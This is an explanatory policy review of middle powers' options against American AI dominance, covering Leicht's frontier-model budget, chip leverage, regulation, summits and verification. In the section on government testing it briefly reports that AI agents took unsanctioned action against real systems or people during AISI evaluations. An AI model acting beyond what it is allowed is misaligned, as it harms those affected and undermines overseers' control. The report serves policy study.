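| Staff | 65 | About 3,150 people, including compensation for the shares they give up |
| Foreign coding agents | 3 | Access to American AI programmers for the first 18 months |
| Political compensation | 80 | Electricity subsidies, payments to host regions, dividends for people who lose out |
| **Total** | **486–511** | |

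The staff figure contains two errors. Its parts add up to $62.5 billion, and the $10 billion for 150 senior researchers is too high. At Leicht's stated pay of $5–8 million a year, they would cost only $3–5 billion over four years. Correcting both errors brings the staff bill down to about $56 billion. That hardly changes the total cost, which depends mostly on chips and data centres. Leicht says he is no expert on those, and claims only that his numbers are the right order of magnitude.

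A bigger problem is that the budget covers developing a model but leaves out most of the cost of serving it. Leicht assumes the project can manage with less compute than an American developer would need, because it will have few customers for most of the four years. But the coalition would be building the model in case the US cut off its access, and if that happened, whole economies would need the new model at once. The coalition would then have to buy many more chips or ration access. Leicht does expect governments to keep subsidising the project after it reaches the frontier, since a single model would stay there for only about three months.

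The coalition could afford the initial sum. The EU, Canada and Australia have a combined GDP of roughly $25 trillion, so $125 billion a year would be about 0.5% of it. Leicht compares the total to Germany's special debt packages, but it is far more than these governments have planned to spend on AI. According to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), the EU opened a tender in July 2026 for up to seven "gigafactories", or large AI computing centres, with up to €10 billion of public money and a hoped-for €20 billion or more from private investors. Together, that is about $35 billion, or one-fourteenth of Leicht's budget, and the first centres will probably not operate until mid-2028.

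Waiting would make the project more expensive because chips are getting scarcer and American developers are pulling further ahead. Leicht said in June that a six-month delay would add at least $100 billion to the cost. By that estimate, a project starting in December 2026 would cost $600 billion or more.

### American chips and reluctant allies

The project would need Nvidia's chips, and the US government could stop Nvidia from selling them. Leicht finds it hard to believe that officials who restricted an American frontier model would let allies buy the chips to build an equivalent that the US could not control. Some American officials favour selling chips to China because they fear that it will otherwise learn to make its own, but they have no such fear about Europe.

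Leicht's main hope for keeping chip sales open is Nvidia, which wants more customers and has influence in Washington. If the US blocked sales anyway, the coalition would withhold lithography machines and other supplies that Nvidia depends on. He thinks this threat is more promising than the usual talk of using ASML as leverage, because a whole coalition would make it and it would pressure Nvidia as well as the US government. The request would also be modest, since the US would only have to let chip sales continue. He expects many Americans to dismiss the project as another doomed European venture until it has most of its chips.

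The threat would be weaker without South Korea's memory and Japan's chipmaking equipment. Leicht doubts that either country, or Britain, would reliably join, since all three still have good relations with the US and rely on it for security. The countries that could best protect the project therefore have the strongest reasons to stay out. The US may also press them to choose between the project and Pax Silica, the supply-chain initiative it leads. Brookings cites an August Reuters report on a draft State Department letter, which told recipients that they could not combine Pax Silica membership with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own." Reuters could not establish whether the department would send the letter.

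The coalition would also need American coding agents (AI systems that write and run software) until it had built its own. Leicht notes that Anthropic already limits the use of its most advanced models for developing rival ones. The coalition could start with Chinese open-weight agents instead, but he thinks this would make it even harder to catch up.

A successful project would still leave its members dependent on the US for new chips. But a chip embargo would hurt them far more slowly than losing access to an API, so they would have more time to respond, which may matter a lot in a crisis.

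### The dispute over fast followers

Leicht rejects the compromise of spending less to stay a few months behind the frontier. If the US withholds its best models and those models are decisive, having weaker ones does not help. If the US keeps selling its best models, importing them is cheaper than building weaker ones.

He also distinguishes two kinds of "fast follower". One is slower but does all its own research, so it spends almost as much as a frontier developer. The other studies frontier models and trains its own on their outputs, which is called distillation. Distillation is cheaper, but it requires access to the frontier models, so it would become much harder if the US restricted that access. Frontier developers could also use their better coding agents to widen the gap.

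The dilemma holds for tasks where a lag of a few months decides the outcome, such as finding software flaws before an attacker does. It is weaker when access is only partly restricted. In June 2026 Anthropic withdrew two models for a few weeks but left its older ones running, so a follower would have helped only if it was better than those older models. In a wider or longer cut-off, a follower could keep hospitals and tax offices running without being the best model in the world. Leicht himself recommends this kind of fallback in *Import Imperatives*. In *The Moonshot* he also concedes that a follower would slightly weaken American leverage and let firms train a model on private data they would not want to share, but he objects to spending a lot on one.

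Garicano and Saa-Requejo make the strongest economic case for middle powers to fund a shared open-weight model one or two tiers behind the frontier. Business customers can switch between models easily, so cheap alternatives limit what frontier developers can charge. In their comparison, the Chinese model MiniMax M2.5 costs $1.15 per million output tokens (fragments of text), while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 costs $25. A shared model would also give its owners a fallback if the US rationed access or one company tried to lock in the whole market. They call the project "probably affordable" but do not estimate its cost.

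One reader of their essay asked why Europe should pay to enter a market that competition may soon make unprofitable. Chinese developers already provide cheap competition, so the case for a shared model depends largely on whether they will keep doing so. Another reader, who had co-written a proposal for a "CERN for AI", cited an American government evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro as evidence that Chinese open models are falling further behind. If so, middle powers have more reason to want an alternative, but they should expect to struggle to build one, since the Chinese developers have more experience and probably more compute than a new European developer would have.

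The US might object even to a model that only follows the frontier. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Tom Reed suggested presenting the project to Washington as a way to stop the best open-weight model from being Chinese. Leicht replied that releasing the model would give terrorists and hostile states every dangerous American capability about four months later, and would undercut American companies' sales. A coalition could avoid the first problem by sharing the weights only among its members. But this would reduce the competitive pressure that Garicano and Saa-Requejo want, because fewer customers could switch to the model.

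Leicht also worries that a government with a few hundred million invested in a national champion may keep hearing that all is well and put off harder decisions until it is too late. It may also push its own offices and firms to use worse products. He says, for example, that French civil servants begin meetings by struggling with a domestic video-call system and then switch to the telephone. A follower is therefore a reasonable fallback if its funding is modest and nobody has to use it, but it is a poor defence against losing access to the frontier.

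### Pooling development

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) is more optimistic about reaching the frontier. It argues that countries can save by training a model together, because the cost of training does not depend on how many people later use the model. It projects that in 2028 the leading training run will cost $6.6 billion and the leading cluster of chips will cost $20.6 billion.

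These figures are much lower than Leicht's because each covers a single run or cluster, while a frontier developer pays for many experiments and several clusters. They may also be too low. The projection for the leading cluster in 2026 was $5.7 billion, but by June Anthropic was paying $15 billion a year to rent a cluster from xAI. The comparison is rough because rent usually includes electricity and the owner's profit. Abecassis and colleagues also expected each EU gigafactory to hold at least 100,000 AI chips. Seven gigafactories of that size would hold about 700,000 chips, less than a quarter of what Leicht thinks the project needs.

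By one count, 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers come from or work in countries other than the US and China. This includes people who have moved to the US, so it shows how many might be open to an offer from home. A coalition would still have to outbid their current employers.

Abecassis and colleagues disagree with Leicht most sharply about partial success. They think a project that fell short of the frontier would still leave its members with skilled staff, good datasets and better infrastructure. Leicht thinks it would not be worth pursuing as a response to an American lockout. He is right if the aim is to replace the best American models, but most of the money in his own budget would go on data centres. If the project failed, its members could use them to run imported or open-weight models, at least until the chips became obsolete. The blueprint has a larger gap in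 how it deals with American pressure. According to its notes, compute means American chips in practice, and its plans assume continued access to them.

Brookings recommends "modular sovereignty" rather than a direct race with the American developers. Countries would pool whatever needs scale, such as large training runs, compute and testing, and keep control of their own applications. They would concentrate on AI for power grids, hospitals, railways, ports and defence industries, where buyers may refuse a Chinese system whatever its price.

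Brookings wants governments to give the coalition's suppliers a market by committing a fixed share of public purchasing in certain categories to them. EU authorities buy about €2 trillion of goods and services a year. Brookings cites Airbus as a model, since it had binding orders and clear responsibility for delivery, and Gaia-X as a warning, since the European cloud project spent years on standards work without producing a rival to the American companies. Countries would get access to shared assets in proportion to what they contributed, and no single member could veto major spending.

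Binding purchases could create the captive market for inferior products that Leicht fears. The risk is smaller for a railway control system than for a general chatbot, because safety and legal control matter more to the buyer than having the newest model. Brookings estimates that the plan would cost several hundred billion dollars over several years, while existing European and national schemes can plausibly provide tens of billions.

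### What governments are building

Canada and Germany have gone furthest in combining their AI companies. In April 2026 Canada's Cohere and Germany's Aleph Alpha announced a plan to join forces, with €500 million in financing from the German retail group Schwarz, according to Schwarz Digits' *Sovereign AI for the World* (2026). In October Cohere completed the first part of a funding round that it hopes will reach C$7 billion, or about US$5 billion. Dina's *‘Frontier fatalism’* (2026) reports that the Canadian government will invest up to $1.14 billion, and that Cohere plans to keep its headquarters in Canada and spend about $1.2 billion on computing there by 2030.

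The money is meant to help Cohere build frontier models, according to Telecompaper's *Cohere raises CAD 7 bln from Canadian govt, Schwarz, BCE*. The full round would equal only about 1% of Leicht's budget, so Cohere could more realistically become a fast follower. Nvidia is one of the investors, so an American chipmaker partly owns this alternative to American AI.

In October, McLauchlan (2026) reported in *Canada to join European supercomputer program, collaborate on tech priorities* that Canada is also joining the EU's shared supercomputer programme. This gives Canada and the EU, the two most likely founders of Leicht's coalition, some shared computing but not a joint model.

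In South Korea's Sovereign AI Foundation Model project, groups of domestic companies compete for public support. According to government figures cited by Brookings, the research group Epoch AI listed eight notable South Korean models from 2025, compared with 59 American and 35 Chinese ones, and four more South Korean models from the first half of 2026. The South Korean models are still behind the best American and Chinese systems.

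Japan's Noetra project is closer to what Brookings recommends, and Brookings suggests building the first joint project around it. Noetra is developing models for robots and factories, with investment from 44 companies and organisations. It plans to train the models on about 27,500 Nvidia chips and aims to have a robotics model around fiscal year 2030.

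## Regulation and summits as sources of influence

Middle powers can also try to shape frontier AI without building it or trading supplies for it. A government can set rules that foreign developers must follow to sell in its market. It can host summits and persuade other governments and companies to sign agreements. It can also offer expertise that others trust, such as safety testing. Rules work only if developers want the customers they would otherwise lose. The influence of a summit depends on who attends and what they will sign, and offering expertise requires skilled staff with access to the models.

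### How one market's rules can spread

In 2012 the legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels Effect" for a pattern in which companies adopt EU rules worldwide because running two versions of a product costs more than running one. The usual example is the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law. Companies had to rebuild the systems that store and process personal data, and then had little reason to keep less protective systems for other countries.

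An AI developer facing such a law will stay in the market if its revenue from customers there exceeds the cost of complying. Leaving is easier while chips are scarce, because the developer can sell the same computing capacity to customers elsewhere. In 2024 Meta withheld a multimodal version of its Llama model from the EU, citing unpredictable regulation.

A developer can also ask Washington to press a foreign government to remove a rule. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes or rules hurt American companies. A middle power that regulates models therefore risks losing access to American chips.

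A developer that stays must decide whether to follow the rules everywhere or only where they apply. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) sets out two opposing views. Christoph argues that AI rules mostly change the documents that accompany a model. A company can write a full risk assessment for European customers and a thin one for everyone else, which costs little because it has already paid to train the model. Iradukunda replies that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, so a separate European version would be expensive.

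They may each be right about different duties. A developer can easily write a report for Brussels alone. If it has trained a model to refuse to help with biological weapons, it will probably sell that model everywhere. Filters that block dangerous answers fall in between, since a developer can switch them on for one region.

### The EU AI Act and South Korea's AI Basic Act

The EU AI Act of 2024 puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that carry "systemic risk", and presumes such risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Since August 2025, these developers have had to test their models, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code of practice that explains how to meet these duties, xAI signed only its safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Under the Act's original timetable, the European Commission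 could, from August 2026, fine model developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the law's rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027.

In January 2026 Leicht judged the Act harshly in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*. He calls the code's safety chapter an effective tool, but expects developers to enlist the US government against any requirement they find too annoying. He also doubts that the code adds much transparency beyond SB 53, a Californian law for frontier developers. The companies' signatures on the code are weak evidence against him, because the companies had already promised most of what it asks for. A better test would be a Commission order to change or withdraw a model that an American company wanted to sell.

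South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, is a milder law. It requires labels on AI-generated content and requires developers to manage the risks of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Large foreign companies must appoint a local representative. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

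Developers want South Korean customers. OpenAI said in 2025 that only the US had more paying ChatGPT subscribers than South Korea. A $20,000 fine is too small to make a company leave such a market or redesign a model. The Korean threshold is the same as the one in California's SB 53, so a developer that already complies with that law may have little to change.

### What twenty jurisdictions have enacted

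Schwab and colleagues mapped AI regulation in the EU and nineteen other jurisdictions, including Britain, Japan, India, Brazil, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates. They define a middle power more broadly than Leicht does, as a jurisdiction that has no frontier developer but has some influence over how companies use models. Their definition includes Kenya and Nigeria, which are drafting some of the most demanding duties for AI providers in the sample.

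Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers read the original texts of laws, guidance, strategies and proposed bills. They recorded every provision on general-purpose AI in four areas:

- assessing risks to a whole sector or society
- evaluating models, or verifying claims about them
- prohibiting certain uses or capabilities, and detecting breaches
- reporting serious incidents

If a full search of a jurisdiction found nothing in one of these areas, they recorded the absence as a finding. They left out voluntary promises by companies, as well as defence and national security, where governments often do not publish the rules.

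Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions have provisions in at least three of the four areas, and eleven have provisions in all four. But only 22% of the provisions are in binding law, and only five jurisdictions have more than one provision in every area. Three-quarters of the binding instruments don't define general-purpose AI, and about four in five of the responsible bodies got their mandates before general-purpose AI became an issue. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction has a binding rule that requires a model's developer to evaluate it.

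Prohibitions cover uses of AI, such as fraud, nearly four times as often as capabilities, such as the ability to help design a pathogen. A government can usually enforce a ban on a use only after somebody has broken it, whereas a ban on a capability requires testing the model before release.

These counts normally include one record for each section of a document, so a long guidance paper can outweigh a short statute, and a Kenyan provision counts as much as an EU one. They also cover only what governments have written, and do not measure whether any developer changed a model as a result.

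Their results mostly fit Leicht's argument that middle powers should govern how people use AI, since most of the binding duties in the study already fall on users, buyers, online platforms and supervised firms. Schwab and colleagues are more hopeful than Leicht, and think a government can fill many of the gaps in its own law without waiting for an international agreement on which capabilities to ban.

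### From Bletchley to Geneva

Britain held the first AI summit in November 2023 at Bletchley Park, and three more followed.

| Summit | Who signed what | What lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries, including the US and China, and the EU acknowledged that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm | Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), under an earlier name, and a regular scientific report on AI safety |
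| Seoul, May 2024 | 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks; ten countries and the EU agreed to link their safety institutes | Company frameworks and a network of state evaluators |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China and India, backed inclusive and sustainable AI; the US and Britain refused | A foundation for public-interest AI |
| Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80 countries, including the US and China, signed a non-binding declaration | Voluntary company promises to share data on AI use and test models in more languages |

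The number of signatories roughly tripled between the Bletchley and Delhi summits, while the promises moved away from dangerous capabilities. The Seoul summit had the most practical effect, although it asked only for voluntary commitments. The companies wrote safety frameworks, and California later made them compulsory for large developers. How much Seoul contributed to that law is unclear, but legislators could point to an existing industry practice. Schwab and colleagues cite Hodes for a similar view, that voluntary commitments can become shared tests and market expectations that work much like regulation.

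Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026) predicted that the Delhi summit would be too crowded to produce meaningful governance. Indian officials expected a quarter of a million people, and the agenda had seven broad themes. Chatham House recommends working out solutions in smaller meetings of experts or neighbouring states, with countries such as Singapore, Brazil or Switzerland as champions, before taking them to the big summits. It also warns that small meetings can repeat existing inequalities of power. For example, eleven states from outside the Council of Europe helped negotiate its AI convention, and none of them was African, according to Schwab and colleagues.

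Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. La Télé's *Sommet sur l'IA 2027 à Genève* (2026) reports that the government has chosen the motto "Bridging Innovation and Trust" and appointed Fabiola Gianotti, who ran the physics laboratory CERN until 2025, to carry out its aims. The government expects to spend about six million Swiss francs. The summit's two priorities, using AI for innovation and social progress and making its development trustworthy, leave the agenda nearly as broad as Delhi's. Albert Rösti, the responsible minister, also wants to include developing countries and connect rule-making more closely with science, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026).

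### Leicht's case against governing from outside

Just before the Delhi summit, Leicht argued in *What AI Summits Are For* that the US and China will govern frontier AI themselves and fight off outside attempts to dictate its pace. He thinks summits should help governments improve their national strategies, and that useful results would be import deals, industrial policies and plans for adopting AI.

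In *The Awareness Gap* (June 2025), he had explained why governments needed such help. He argues that middle powers underestimate how fast AI is improving and therefore bargain badly. His main evidence is how they responded to the Biden administration's short-lived AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three tiers with different limits on importing chips. India was in the second tier and EU members were split between tiers, yet he saw no serious public reaction from their leaders. By his account, only the United Arab Emirates had negotiated as if chips mattered.

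Visits from the heads of AI companies do not necessarily help, since European officials told him that such visits had made them suspect hype. He would prefer local experts and trusted American security officials to deliver the message.

Part of this argument is now out of date. Leicht thought no single piece of news would alert these governments to the problem, but the June 2026 order against Anthropic's models prompted European politicians to call for AI sovereignty within days. Many governments still lack a plan, which Leicht also criticized.

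His January essay is aimed at AI safety advocates, meaning the funders, researchers and campaigners who worry about catastrophic risks from advanced AI. He says many of them see middle powers as a way to change what American and Chinese developers do. They have promoted regulation in Europe, a treaty, and a call at the UN for "red lines" that no AI may cross. He gives two reasons to stop using middle powers this way.

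The first is that regulation no longer works as a source of influence. Foreign rules are most likely to succeed when mid-level officials negotiate them quietly, as happened with data protection, and AI now gets too much attention for that. A paper by the organisations Conjecture and ControlAI sets out a plan in which middle powers threaten to sabotage an ally's digital infrastructure. Leicht credits the paper with honesty about what real pressure would take, but he considers the plan impossible to win support for, since any country could gain by abandoning it.

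The second reason is political damage. American opponents can present AI safety as a European import, and governments elsewhere distrust people who ask them to use their limited influence on a global cause.

Leicht wants advocates to appeal to national interests. Rich middle powers make attractive targets for criminals with AI tools, and their governments may be slow to prepare, so advocates could help them build defences. These countries could also lose jobs and tax revenue to American companies they cannot easily tax, and instability in them could make the development of advanced AI more dangerous for everyone. He leaves open the possibility that a middle power strengthened in this way could later influence frontier development.

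Advocates of red lines reply that they expect a crisis to make governments want rules quickly, and think having a draft ready will help. Chatham House (2026) considers global coordination close to impossible now and similarly recommends preparing for the aftermath of an AI-driven crisis. Leicht doubts that the US would let other countries dictate its AI policy even then. The disagreement is about how an American government would behave after a serious accident, and nobody has yet been able to observe that.

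### Testing models for other governments

Britain has the strongest claim to influence through expertise. In April 2026 AISI tested Anthropic's Mythos model and showed that it could exploit security weaknesses. According to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026), the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said many countries wanted to learn from this work, and named France, Germany and Canada as partners. ADS Group's *UK and Australia pact to address fast-moving AI security risks* reports that Australia has since signed an agreement between its own institute and AISI. The UK government also coordinates the international network that grew out of the Seoul summit.

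Government testers can find things that outsiders would otherwise learn only from the companies. Schwab and colleagues note that in July 2026 AISI disclosed nineteen events in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people during its tests.

But Schwab and colleagues also found that almost none of the evaluation bodies in their sample can act on what they discover. AISI can warn ministers about a model but cannot stop an American company from releasing it, and Britain still has to secure access by other means.

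### Verifying agreements between rivals

Middle powers could also verify agreements between the US and China. Suppose both countries promised not to train models above a certain size. Each would want proof that the other was complying, such as records of how its chips were used, but neither would want the other's inspectors in its data centres. A third country could build the monitoring equipment, train the inspectors and report the results.

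*The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification* argues that Britain should work on verifying AI agreements. It compares the task to checking nuclear agreements and suggests that AISI start by joining existing projects. Its author, tomsmilton, runs Amodo, a Sheffield company that works on verification, and discloses this interest. However, the US and China have no such agreement to verify, and China may not regard a close intelligence ally of the US as neutral. Switzerland or Singapore might be more acceptable as verifiers, while Britain could still develop the methods.

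Astralis Foundation and its partner Macroscopic Ventures offered about $10 million in private funding for work on middle powers as independent evaluators, neutral verifiers and suppliers of talent, mostly in grants of $100,000 to $2 million. Their call for proposals, *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, closed on 23 October 2026. As evidence that these countries can make AI safer, they cite the EU AI Act, Britain's institute, and a research agenda that Singapore drew up with scientists from the US, China and elsewhere.

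In January Leicht asked funders to launch calls for proposals on middle powers, and he is one of the advisers to this one. The call covers his concerns about awareness and leverage, but it also has a section on using leverage to make AI safer. That is close to the approach he had called untenable, except that countries build up their strength first.

### Britain's G20 presidency

Britain holds the G20 presidency in 2027 and hopes to broker a global agreement on AI. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in September that the prime minister was presenting the country as an honest broker.

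On 30 November Burnham presented his principles to a parliamentary committee. They cover human control, transparency, independent verification and sharing the benefits of AI. He quoted a letter from AISI warning that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) calls the proposed agreement the "Manchester Compact" and says it would include human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks.

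One advantage of the G20 over a coalition of middle powers is that both the US and China are members, but it works by consensus, so either can block an agreement. Rogers (2026), in *Britain’s chairing of the G20 should start with the Commonwealth*, notes that the US boycotted the 2025 summit in South Africa. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), citing Politico, lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a tight timetable among the obstacles. Leaders will not meet until November 2027, and Burnham admits that the world cannot wait that long.

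Chatham House supports the attempt. *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) urged Britain in October to help other middle powers cooperate. In *How the UK should push for safer AI*, Krasodomski (2026) thinks the presidency gives Britain a chance to lead on guardrails, but only if the US and China take part.

Britain is also asking others to accept safeguards that it has not yet put into its own law. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government will seek a common international standard before it introduces dedicated AI legislation, despite pressure from Parliament. Waiting spares British companies from rules that their competitors do not face, but it also means Britain cannot show other governments a working example and would have little in place if the talks failed.

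### An agreement that needs both great powers

Some proposals leave middle powers much less room to lead. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that expects superintelligence to be catastrophic, published a draft international agreement to prevent anyone from building it too soon. A coalition led by the US and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the threshold above which the EU presumes systemic risk. Members would also move their AI chips into monitored facilities and restrict research that could help developers get around the limit.

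The draft treats American and Chinese participation as essential, because either country could otherwise continue alone with the chips and researchers it already has. A coalition of Britain, the EU, Japan and Canada could adopt every clause and still not slow the leading developers much unless it also cut off their supplies.

Under such an agreement, middle powers would still have to accept the limits themselves, keep new chips out of unmonitored data centres and perhaps provide inspectors. Britain and Switzerland could develop inspection methods before the US and China agree to anything, but only the US and Chinese governments can decide to let the inspectors in.
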